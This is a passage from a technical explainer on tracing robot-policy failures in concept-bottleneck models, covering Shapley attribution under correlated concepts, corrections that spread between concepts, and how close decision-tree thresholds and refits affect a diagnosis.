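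For all three rules, the marginal values equal the contributions in the table, while the conditional values are −0.5 each. The credit for an unused concept shrinks as the correlation weakens. If the object and bread values followed a joint normal distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional version would assign −0.4 to the object value and −0.6 to the bread value. With no correlation, both versions would assign zero to the object value.

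Conditional values can also understate a fact's importance when several concepts in the list describe it. If the three plate concepts always agree and together account for −1.2, each gets −0.4 and ranks below an unrelated concept with −0.5, although the fact they describe mattered more.

### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the marginal version is right. They see the effect of removing an input from a model as a causal question, and say researchers had confused observing a value with setting it. SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, was based on the conditional version in theory, but parts of the software used the marginal one as an approximation. According to Janzing and colleagues, this encouraged other researchers to replace the correct marginal calculation with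 the flawed conditional one.

According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), defenders of the conditional version object that marginal values can give wrong explanations when inputs are highly correlated. One problem is that the marginal version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as bread in the microwave but no object in it. A linear rule behaves predictably on such combinations, but a neural network may not. Suppose a network has learned the score 2ĉ₁ − 10(ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)², where ĉ₁ is the bread value and ĉ₂ the object value. When the two values are equal, this score matches the (2, 0) rule. But if both values start at 0.3, correcting only the bread value to 1 would lower the score from 0.6 to −2.9, while correcting both would raise it to 2.0.

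Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. One experiment used a model that predicts loan defaults. As *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) describes the test, it measured how much an applicant could change the predicted risk by setting one feature to its average. Marginal values were the better guide. A second experiment tried to discover which genes really mattered, and conditional values found more of them when the model used few inputs. Marginal values did better with a model that spread its weights over correlated genes than with the sparse one. The bread example shows why the two approaches can agree, since conditional values for the weights (2, 0) and marginal values for (1, 1) are both (−0.5, −0.5).

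Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for most explanations of models. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument for tracing a failure to a concept value, because whether correcting a value would have repaired the decision is a question about the model. With the weights (2, 0), correcting the object value because of its conditional credit of −0.5 would change nothing. The conditional value instead measures how much the object value lets an observer predict about the decision. Neither version shows whether the model predicted any concept incorrectly.

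*Causal Shapley Values* defines a third version, in which setting one value changes others only along known causal links. Putting bread in a microwave causes an object to be there, so with the weights (0, 2), the bread value would get −0.5, entirely through its indirect effect on the object value. With (2, 0), the object value would get 0. But these causal links are between facts about the kitchen. An ordinary concept-bottleneck model computes both values directly from the picture, and neither affects the other, so for a misreading the causal version gives the same answer as the marginal one.

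### What concept predictors learn from correlated data

The examples so far depend on each value responding at least to its own concept. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. When they edited the bill out of a bird photograph, their model still confidently predicted three concepts about the bill. Two of those predictions remained even when the whole head was removed.

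For a controlled test, they generated pictures that each contained two to four 3D shapes and made one pair of shapes always appear together. They then tested the concept predictor on pictures in which the shapes appeared independently. The table shows some of the results. (A torus is a ring, and an icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles.)

| Pair in training | Accuracy on first shape | Accuracy on second shape | Largest drop on another shape |
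|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% | None below 97% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | None below 98% |

In the first two rows, the model seems to have learned one shape and used it to predict the other. If the test pictures contained two, three or four different shapes equally often, a model that predicted an icosphere exactly when a torus was present would be right 44.4 per cent of the time, close to the measured 43.1. In the last two rows, the model learned each shape only partly.

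The drops in accuracy on other shapes also matter for diagnosis. Cylinders appeared independently of cones and cubes in training, yet the model recognised them less well when it had failed to learn cubes. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the model never learned. In support of this, training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders from 80.7 to 99.0 per cent. Separate networks didn't help with the icosphere, which always appeared with a torus in training, because the training pictures still provided no basis for telling the two apart.

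Weaker correlations did less damage. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, and accuracy on the torus never fell. If each shape is in half the pictures, a correlation of 0.9 means that 5 per cent of pictures contain one shape without the other. With fewer training pictures, accuracy began to fall at lower correlations.

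An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues detected it by measuring accuracy only on pictures with one of the two concepts, or by erasing a concept and checking whether its value fell. The two checks can disagree. On traffic signs, the model was less accurate on "number 2" when "number 1" didn't match it, which suggested that it used the 1 to recognise the 2. But erasing the 1 changed neither value much, while erasing the 2 changed both. Other features of the signs may have been involved.

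At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight in training to pictures with just one of the two concepts raised accuracy from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent for an icosphere paired with a torus, and from 75.6 to 83.2 per cent for a cube paired with a cone. This can't work at a correlation of 1, because no picture then has just one of the concepts.

Later research has studied how models represent correlated concepts. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that leading models failed to capture the relationships between concepts and had unstable representations. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from the finding that when concepts often appear together, the directions a network uses to represent them overlap. Its method pushes these directions towards right angles, which made it easier to insert or remove a single concept. But using right angles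 makes an assumption about how the concepts relate, and it would be a poor one for "bread in a microwave" and "object in a microwave", since the first implies the second.

### Corrections that spread to other concepts

If a person tells a model that the bread is in the microwave, the model should also infer that the microwave contains an object. An ordinary concept-bottleneck model, however, changes only the value that the person corrected. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that also updates the values of related concepts. In the paper's example, a model that is told a yellow warbler's main colour is yellow should also predict a yellow crown with higher probability.

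The stochastic model predicts a joint normal distribution for the concepts' logits, ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)). For each picture, it outputs a mean μ for every logit and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together. When a person sets the first group of logits to η₁, the expected values of the others become

μ₂ + Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹(η₁ − μ₁).

Σ₁₁ contains the covariances within the corrected group, and Σ₂₁ those between the remaining concepts and the corrected ones.

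Suppose the bread and object values are both 0.3, so both logits are −0.85. Each logit has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A person marks the bread as present, which raises its value to 0.95 and its logit to 2.94. The bread logit rises by 3.79, so the object logit rises by 0.8 × 3.79 = 3.03, to 2.19. The object value goes from 0.30 to about 0.90, although the person corrected only the bread value.

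If η₁ is too low, confirming a concept can lower its predicted value. Suppose η₁ comes from the usual 95th percentile, which is 0.95 for the bread value. If the model had already given the bread 0.97, confirming the bread would lower its logit by 0.53, which would in turn lower the object value from 0.90 to about 0.85. To avoid this, Vandenhirtz and colleagues always move a logit in the direction of the person's answer. They also keep the new logits within a region that is plausible under the model, so that one correction doesn't overwhelm all its other estimates.

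Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified the species in 69.9 per cent of bird photographs, compared with 67.7 per cent for an ordinary model with concept values rounded to 0 or 1. Its accuracy also rose faster as a simulated user corrected the most uncertain concepts. An earlier method that predicts concepts one after another also captures dependencies between them, but it took 15 times as long to run.

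*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the covariance to an existing model without changing the rest of it. The table compares versions that use a single covariance matrix for all bird photographs. The third and fourth columns give the area under the curve of species accuracy against the number of corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy before correction | Area, most uncertain concepts first | Area, random order | Training time |
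|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.893 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.909 | 8,134 s |
| Covariance added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 740 s extra |
| Covariance added afterwards, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.885 | 14,084 s extra |

The last version performed best when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first but worst when the order was random, even though spreading a correction is supposed to help. The results also come from one dataset, in which every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so the covariance may partly describe which attributes belong to the same species. If someone corrected one value for an unusual crow, the model might adjust the others towards those of a typical crow.

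### Whether a spreading correction still blames one concept

In the invented example, correcting the bread value would fix the decision even with the weights (0, 2), which ignore bread. The person's answer is evidence about the scene, so the object value would rise to 0.90 and the score to about 1.8, above the cut-off of 1.5. A successful correction therefore shows that the answer was informative, but not that the decision depended on the bread value.

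Two runs can separate the effects of a correction. The first changes only the corrected value, and the second lets the others respond. With the weights (1, 1), the score rises from 0.6 to 1.3 in the first run and to about 1.9 in the second, so correcting the bread value adds roughly 0.7 directly and another 0.6 by changing the object value. Hoffmann and colleagues' design suits this test because switching off the covariance restores the original model. Only the first run tests the claim that correcting the bread value alone would have given the right decision.

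When a correction spreads to other concepts, it can also make a correct value wrong. Suppose the microwave contains a cup but no bread, and the model gives 0.7 for bread and 0.8 for object. Correcting the bread value to "absent" with the same covariance would lower the object value to 0.16, even though the cup is still there. This happens because a normal distribution assumes the relationship holds equally well whether bread is present or absent. Bread does guarantee an object, but a microwave without bread may still contain something else.

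Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) may have seen this effect in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. On animal photographs, their model's average concept AUROC fell slightly after the first corrections and recovered with more corrections. An ordinary stochastic model showed a similar dip. Spoiled values are one possible explanation, though the paper doesn't test it.

Their model also adds 20 unnamed numbers to the joint distribution, so correcting a concept can change those as well. With only 22 bird concepts, it identified 68.2 per cent of species, compared with 49.0 per cent for a stochastic model without the extra numbers. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90 per cent.

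Letting the unnamed numbers change after a correction might prevent some of the harm that Verghese and colleagues proved possible when those numbers stay fixed. In that proof, the residual Z records whether the unlisted fact U differs from the estimate of C. After a correction, Z should therefore move in the same direction as the estimate when U is 0 and in the opposite direction when U is 1. A single covariance for all pictures can't do both, but one predicted separately for each picture could in principle. However, this design makes failures harder to diagnose, because a correction may now repair a decision by changing numbers that nobody can check against the scene.

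### When to blame a group

If the model misread both microwave values, it may be most accurate to attribute the failure to the pair and say that the model didn't recognise that the microwave contained bread. Treating the pair as a single player in the Shapley calculation also removes the ambiguity in the numbers, because the pair gets −1 for all three sets of weights. The marginal and conditional versions of the calculation both give the pair −1, as long as the other concepts are independent of it.

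Blaming a group of concepts makes sense if they describe the same fact in every scene the policy is likely to encounter, the model got all of them wrong, and correcting them together repairs the decision. If the bread value were 0.3 and the object value 0.9, only the bread value would be wrong, and blaming both would hide the fact that the model detected something in the microwave but did not identify it as bread. Some disagreements must involve an error whatever the scene, such as a bread value of 0.9 with an object value of 0.1, because any bread in the microwave is also an object in it.

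Testers should choose the groups of concepts before they look at the failures, for example by using the concepts' meanings or the correlations between their labels. Otherwise, they could keep adding concepts to a group until the correction worked. When a group correction works, any smaller corrections that would have been enough are also worth reporting.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, in diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, changing correlated concepts together corrected considerably more missed cases and false alarms than changing concepts independently. The interventions set concepts to mean or median values, and medians corrected more errors than means. The results are therefore good evidence that changing concepts in groups is effective at changing decisions, but weaker evidence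 that the model had misread those concepts.

Testing one concept at a time can also make a group of correlated concepts look unimportant. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes this problem for language models. If a question mentions a person's race and name, removing the race may have little effect because the model can infer it from the name. The paper suggests changing both together. Removing the bread concept from the robot's policy and retraining the decision rule would have the same problem, since the new rule could use the object value instead.

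### Scenes that separate the concepts

How to separate correlated concepts depends on the kind of correlation. To find out which value an existing decision rule uses, one can read the weights or the decision path, or change one value at a time and recompute the decision. Neither method requires a new scene.

Finding out what the concept predictor responds to requires pictures in which the concepts differ. For the bread task, these could show a cup in the microwave. A predictor that recognises bread should give a low value for "bread inside microwave" and a high one for "object inside microwave". If it gives a high value for both, it is probably responding to anything behind the door. About ten pictures with different objects would usually be enough to tell. If a predictor wrongly predicted bread in only 10 per cent of such pictures, the chance of it making this error in five or more out of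 ten would be less than 1 in 500. The same pictures, correctly labelled, could then help retrain the predictor.

To find out which concept the rule should use, researchers also need to know the right action in those scenes. If the robot has to heat bread and the microwave contains only a cup, "close the microwave" is presumably wrong, so the rule should depend on whether bread is inside. If the task were to close the door on whatever was inside, the rule should depend on whether any object is inside. The five expert runs for this task can't distinguish these rules, however many frames researchers take from them, because only bread ever goes into the microwave.

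Knowledge of what causes what can sometimes replace such scenes. For example, anyone who knows that the task is to heat bread can tell that it requires bread. Marcou and colleagues describe an approach that builds this knowledge into the model by arranging concepts in a causal graph, so that corrections spread along its links. In such a model, correcting "bread inside microwave" could raise "object inside microwave" without the reverse being true. The graph still has to be specified or learned, and data in which two concepts never differ can't show the direction of the link between them.

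## Theory and tests of close decision thresholds

A decision tree can select a different skill because of a tiny difference in one concept's value, even if that concept is unrelated to every other concept and its value carries no hidden information. This makes blaming a concept for a failure uncertain in two ways. The concept's value may be so close to a threshold that a slightly different image would have changed the choice. The tree may also test the concept at several thresholds so close together that a single edit to its value crosses more than one.

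### A near miss and a clear miss

Wen and colleagues give numbers for two of their robot's mistakes. The table compares the margins, meaning the distance between each value and its threshold. The probabilities in the table depend on invented noise levels, which are explained below.

| | "Bread inside microwave" | "Cabinet door open" |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.555 | 0.20 |
| Threshold | 0.578 | 0.29 |
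| Margin | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Chance of a flip, noise of 0.05 in the value | 32% | 4% |
| Margin in logits | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Chance of a flip, noise of 0.2 in the logit | 32% | 0.7% |

A test depends only on whether the concept value ĉ exceeds the threshold τ. Raising the bread value by 0.03 would therefore have changed the choice in the same way as lowering its threshold by 0.03, and no edit to this one decision can show which number was wrong. Telling them apart requires an outside standard, such as a cut at 0.5. The bread value of 0.555 counts as true under that cut, so the learned threshold is as plausible a source of the error as the value. The cabinet value is too low for an open door under both the learned threshold and the 0.5 cut, so it is much more reasonable to blame the concept value in that case.

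Other scenes provide a better standard than 0.5. A developer could take frames that a person has labeled for whether the bread is in the microwave, and find the cutoff that best separates the frames with bread from those without. If that cutoff is below 0.555, the concept predictor worked correctly and the tree's threshold is badly placed. The developer could also lower the threshold to 0.55 and rerun every recorded decision, because a new threshold affects every input that reaches the test. If the change fixes this mistake and causes no others, moving the threshold is probably the easier repair.

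### How often noise would flip a test

Two pictures of the same scene rarely give exactly the same concept value, because the lighting and the camera's own noise vary. If the value varies around ĉ with a standard deviation s, and the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that it lands on the other side of the threshold is

P(flip) = Φ(−|ĉ − τ|/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If s is 0.05, the bread value is 0.46 standard deviations from its threshold and the cabinet value is 1.8, which gives the 32 and 4 per cent in the table. In about one in three similar pictures, the robot would have closed the microwave without any correction.

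This calculation treats the single observed value as the centre of the variation, but that value is noisy too. Allowing for noise in both the old and the new picture raises the standard deviation to 0.05·√2, or about 0.07, and the chances to 37 and 10 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on s, because a small margin makes a decision fragile only if the noise is of similar size. If the bread value varied by only 0.005 between frames, it would be more than four standard deviations below its threshold, and almost every frame would produce the same mistake.

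Averaging several frames wouldn't fix the bread mistake. With ten independent frames, the noise would fall from 0.05 to 0.016, but the chance of choosing correctly would also fall, from 32 to 7 per cent, because the typical value is on the wrong side of the threshold and smaller noise would push it across less often. Averaging helps when the typical value is on the right side and a single bad frame causes the mistake.

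A decision also depends on every test along its path. If each of four tests independently had a 5 per cent chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip would be about 19 per cent.

### Logits and calibration

The disturbance needed to cross a margin of a given size depends on where the margin lies on the scale. In Wen and colleagues' predictor, disturbances in the image act on the weighted sum, before σ turns it into a concept value. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes stochastic concept-bottleneck models in the same way, with normal noise on the logit, ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)), followed by σ. A small change in the logit moves the concept value by about a quarter as much when the value is near 0.5, but by only about a fiftieth as much when it is near 0.02.

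Margins are therefore worth comparing in logits as well. The cabinet margin is about four times the bread margin on the ordinary scale but more than five times in logits. Near the bread value, noise of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.2 logits. If the cabinet logit had the same noise, its chance of a flip would be 0.7 per cent instead of 4 per cent. The two scales differ more near 0 and 1. A value of 0.02 with a threshold of 0.05 has a margin of only 0.03 on the ordinary scale but 0.95 in logits, which is ten times the bread margin in logits.

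Even logit margins aren't directly comparable between concepts, because the predictor can scale each concept's logits by a different factor. If training had doubled one concept's logits, its margin and noise would both have doubled, and a tree fitted to the new values would make practically the same choices. Dividing the margin by the noise cancels the scale factor.

Calibration also determines what a cut at 0.5 means. In a calibrated model, 55.5 per cent of frames with a bread value of 0.555 would have bread in the microwave, so treating the bread as absent would be wrong slightly more often than right. In Wen and colleagues' training labels, "false" could also mean "unsure", which probably lowered the values of facts that were true but unclear. If so, the best cut for bread may be below 0.5, which would make the threshold of 0.578 look worse. The same bias could explain part of the low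 cabinet value.

### How a tree gets its thresholds

The software that Wen and colleagues used tests cuts halfway between neighbouring training values and picks the one that best separates the skills. Suppose the highest bread value below a cut was 0.41 and the lowest above it was 0.746. The threshold would be 0.578, but any cut between those two values would separate the training frames equally well, so the data would not show which side a value of 0.555 belongs on. If the highest value below the cut had been 0.35 instead, the threshold would have been 0.548 and the robot would have chosen correctly.

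When the two groups overlap, there may be a single best cut, but finding it can take a lot of data. In *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, Banerjee and McKeague (2007) proved that if the average outcome changes smoothly with the input, the error in a fitted split point shrinks only with the cube root of the number of examples. Halving the error then takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for an ordinary average. A sharp jump in the outcome is much easier to locate. If the outcome doesn't change at all, no cut is better than any other, and *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that the cube-root result doesn't apply.

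The robot's training data contains less information about thresholds than its size suggests, because the Heat-Bread frames show only 35 moments, and pairing them adds no new scenes.

### Two thresholds on one concept

The trees for Coffee must test some concepts more than once. They contain 55.4 tests on average but can test only 42 values, the current and previous values of 21 concepts. In an average tree, at least 13 tests must therefore reuse a value tested elsewhere in the tree.

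Each part of a tree chooses its thresholds using only the training examples that reach it, so two thresholds for the same concept can differ slightly by chance. Consider an invented tree for the first three skills of the bread task:

- If the bread value is above 0.58, the tree chooses "close the microwave".
- If the bread value is at most 0.58 and the door value is at most 0.5, it chooses "open the microwave".
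- If the bread value is at most 0.58 and the door value is above 0.5, it tests the bread value again. Above 0.55 it chooses "close the microwave", and otherwise "move the bread into the microwave".

In the actual scene, the door is open and the bread is inside, so the right skill is "close the microwave". The model gives a bread value of 0.54. The table shows the effect of raising that value, both when the model predicts the door's state correctly and when it doesn't.

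| Bread value | Choice if the door value is 0.9 | Choice if the door value is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (original) | Move the bread into the microwave | Open the microwave |
| 0.56 | Close the microwave | Open the microwave |
| 0.59 | Close the microwave | Close the microwave |
| 1.0 | Close the microwave | Close the microwave |

Moving the bread value just past one threshold at a time can show which test mattered. Setting it to 1.0 can't, because that crosses both thresholds and repairs the decision in both columns. When the door value is 0.9, the bread value only has to cross 0.55, a margin of 0.01. When the door value is 0.4, the bread value has to cross 0.58, a margin of 0.04. In that second case, correcting only the door value to 1 would not repair the decision, because the tree would then test the bread value against 0.55 and choose to move the bread.

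The two mistakes also differ in how easily noise would reverse them. If the bread value has noise of 0.05 and the door value stays fixed, similar pictures would lead to the right skill 42 per cent of the time with a door value of 0.9 and 21 per cent with 0.4.

This finer test intervenes on the concept without correcting it, because 0.56 isn't the concept's true value. The test identifies which threshold mattered, but a person still has to look at the scene to find out whether the model's prediction about the bread was wrong.

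If two tests of the same concept lie on branches that split at a different concept, an input can reach only one of them, and its decision path shows which. Reporting only that setting bread to 1.0 repaired ten decisions doesn't show whether the same test failed in all ten.

### How much trees change with new training data

If small changes in the training data move the thresholds, a diagnosis may apply to only one version of the tree. Some evidence suggests that small trees are fairly stable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a model that predicts by adding up one curve per feature and uses small trees to choose which curve applies. Across 24 datasets, 71 per cent of features kept the same full tree structure in all five refits. When a rule appeared in at least three refits, its threshold typically varied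 by 0.08 of the feature's standard deviation. The larger trees in a robot policy would probably agree less across refits, because CALM's trees have at most two levels and the 71 per cent includes features that had no tree in any refit.

Even that much variation could reverse the bread decision. Suppose the bread value is 0.9 at the four steps when bread is in the microwave and 0.1 at the other three. Its standard deviation is then 0.40, and 0.08 times that is 0.03, which is more than the margin of 0.023. The same calculation for the cabinet door, which is open at three of nine steps, also gives 0.03, but this is only a third of the cabinet door's margin.

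Refitting a tree can also change which concepts it uses. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, repeatedly fitted trees to parts of a health survey of 3,683 people to predict a measure of blood sugar. Ordinary trees always used the two most important variables and never the two least important, but their use of the others varied considerably. Another kind of tree, built to imitate a large collection of trees, used the same seven variables every time. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary trees and about as stable. Refitted robot trees might likewise select the same skill using different concepts.

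Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, found much more variation in 127 software-engineering problems. Twenty runs gave similar predictions for only 2.9 per cent of test cases with default settings and 13.7 per cent with better ones. The better settings left the trees' structures as varied as before. But each run also selected its own training examples, at most 200, so a tree refitted to a fixed dataset should vary less. Rayegan and colleagues point to the formula for choosing the tests in each tree as one cause. Wen and colleagues used entropy as this formula, which is more sensitive to rare outcomes than the common alternative, Gini impurity.

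The suspected concept can differ even between two trees that make identical decisions. Suppose both trees close the microwave only if the door is open and the bread is inside, but one tests the door first and the other tests the bread first. If the model misreads both concepts as false, Wen and colleagues' procedure traces the failure to the door in one tree and the bread in the other. McTavish, Boner and colleagues counted such duplicates among nearly optimal trees in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). On data about rearrests after prison, an average of 12,785 trees contained only 2,135 that differed in their decisions. On data about whether people accept coupons, only 55 of 666 trees differed in their decisions.

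McTavish and colleagues convert each tree to a logical formula that is the same for all trees that make the same decisions. A correcting set also depends only on the decisions, not on the order of the tests. In the microwave example, it contains both concepts for either tree. Comparing correcting sets across refitted trees therefore does not count a change in test order as a disagreement.

A general measure of how much two trees differ is less useful for diagnosis. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, match the paths of two trees and compare the range of values that each path allows. By this measure, moving a threshold from 0.578 to 0.548 changes a path by only 0.015, while testing the object value instead of the bread value changes it by 0.578. Yet the small shift would reverse the bread decision. Their method of selecting stable trees could still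 help before any failure occurs. In six medical problems, it made trees 38 per cent more stable on average but reduced predictive power by 4.6 per cent.

### Refitting the robot's tree

Refits for the robot should leave out whole runs instead of single frames, since frames from the same moment are very similar. Five runs give ten groups of three and five groups of four, for a total of 15 smaller training sets. Wen and colleagues' training takes less than two minutes per task, so all 15 refits for a task would take at most half an hour.

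*Stability Assessment for Tree Learners* documents an existing program for such checks, which refits a tree on resampled data and summarises which variables and cut points the refitted trees use. *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales*, which applies the program to questionnaires, states that by default it fits 500 trees, each on 63.2 per cent of the data.

The spread of thresholds across these refits would not be a confidence interval. Banerjee and McKeague explain that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, fails for split points. Smaller samples drawn without replacement do work, but the theory requires each sample's share of the data to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows, and these refits each use three or four of the five runs.

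*MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* reports this kind of stability for individual patients. Its model was developed on 49 patients and refitted 1,000 times. On average, 26.3 per cent of the refitted models classified a patient differently from the original model, and for six patients more than half of the refitted models did.

*Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model* also reports a margin. It converts the weights of a model for acute pelvic pain into whole points. One weight was 0.064 above a rounding boundary, and its points changed in 58.5 per cent of 800 refits. Readers could not have told from the margin alone how unstable those points were.

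### Attaching uncertainty to concept values

Some concept-bottleneck models estimate from a single picture how uncertain each concept value is. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that uncertainty in one such design, the Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Model, rose when something hid the relevant part of a bird or animal, and that higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), however, the same design often gave low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see. This comparison is weak evidence against the design because it rests on a few randomly chosen pictures and favours the paper's own method.

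For ordinary concept values, the same paper measures uncertainty as ĉ(1 − ĉ), which is highest at 0.5. This is a poor guide to a tree's weak points, because its thresholds may be elsewhere. With the cabinet threshold of 0.29, a value of 0.28 is a near miss and a value of 0.5 is comfortably above, yet the formula gives 0.20 for the near miss and 0.25 for the safer value. If a model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the logit, a better measure is the chance that the value exceeds the threshold:

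P(ĉ > τ) = Φ((μ − ln(τ/(1 − τ)))/s).

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead uses several predictors for each concept, five by default, and reports the range from the lowest to the highest estimate. The method is for text, but the same idea would work for a robot. Suppose five predictors gave bread values of 0.48, 0.53, 0.555, 0.58 and 0.63. The average is 0.555, but the range includes the threshold of 0.578, and two of the five predictors would have led to the right skill. If five cabinet values ranged from 0.14 to 0.27, none would have reached 0.29.

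The method separately estimates how ambiguous the input is. More training pictures may help if the predictors disagree, but if glare hides the inside of the microwave, the robot needs a better view. Even when the predictors agree, a value may not mean what its name suggests, because they could all have learned the same wrong cue. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore also treats a mismatch between a value and its intended concept as a form of uncertainty.

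Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds such sets by comparing a picture's concept values with the typical values for each class and keeping every class that is close enough. In the bread case, the set might contain both "open the microwave" and "close the microwave". The robot would then have good reason to ask for help, but the set wouldn't identify the bread value as the source of the doubt. The guarantee holds only on average over many cases, and only if new scenes resemble those used to set the cut-off.

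### What to report with a diagnosis

A diagnosis should report the margin between the concept's value and the nearest threshold at which the skill would change, both as a plain difference and in logits. It should also report how much the value varies over neighbouring frames. Wen and colleagues' camera takes ten frames a second, so the last second before the arm starts to move would give ten values. These frames share the same lighting and object positions, so the values would probably vary less than they do between runs.

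To check whether a failure was traced to the right cause, a developer can count how many refitted trees choose the right skill, how many make a mistake that is traced to the same concept, and how many make one that is traced to a different concept. If most choose the right skill, the original threshold is more likely to be at fault. If most make the same mistake and it is traced to the same concept, the concept value is more likely to be at fault. It helps to refit the tree alone first, because retraining the concept predictor too can change the value as well as the threshold.

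Wen and colleagues give the value and threshold for the bread and cabinet cases, enough to calculate the margins. They don't report the noise over neighbouring frames or how often a failure traces to the same concept when the tree is refitted. However, they trained five versions of each policy, and these were not identical. All five Fruits-Snacks trees had eight tests, but the number of concepts on their decision paths averaged 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which fits three trees with five concepts and two with six. Running all five versions on the cabinet picture would show how many made the same mistake and whether it traced to the door each time.
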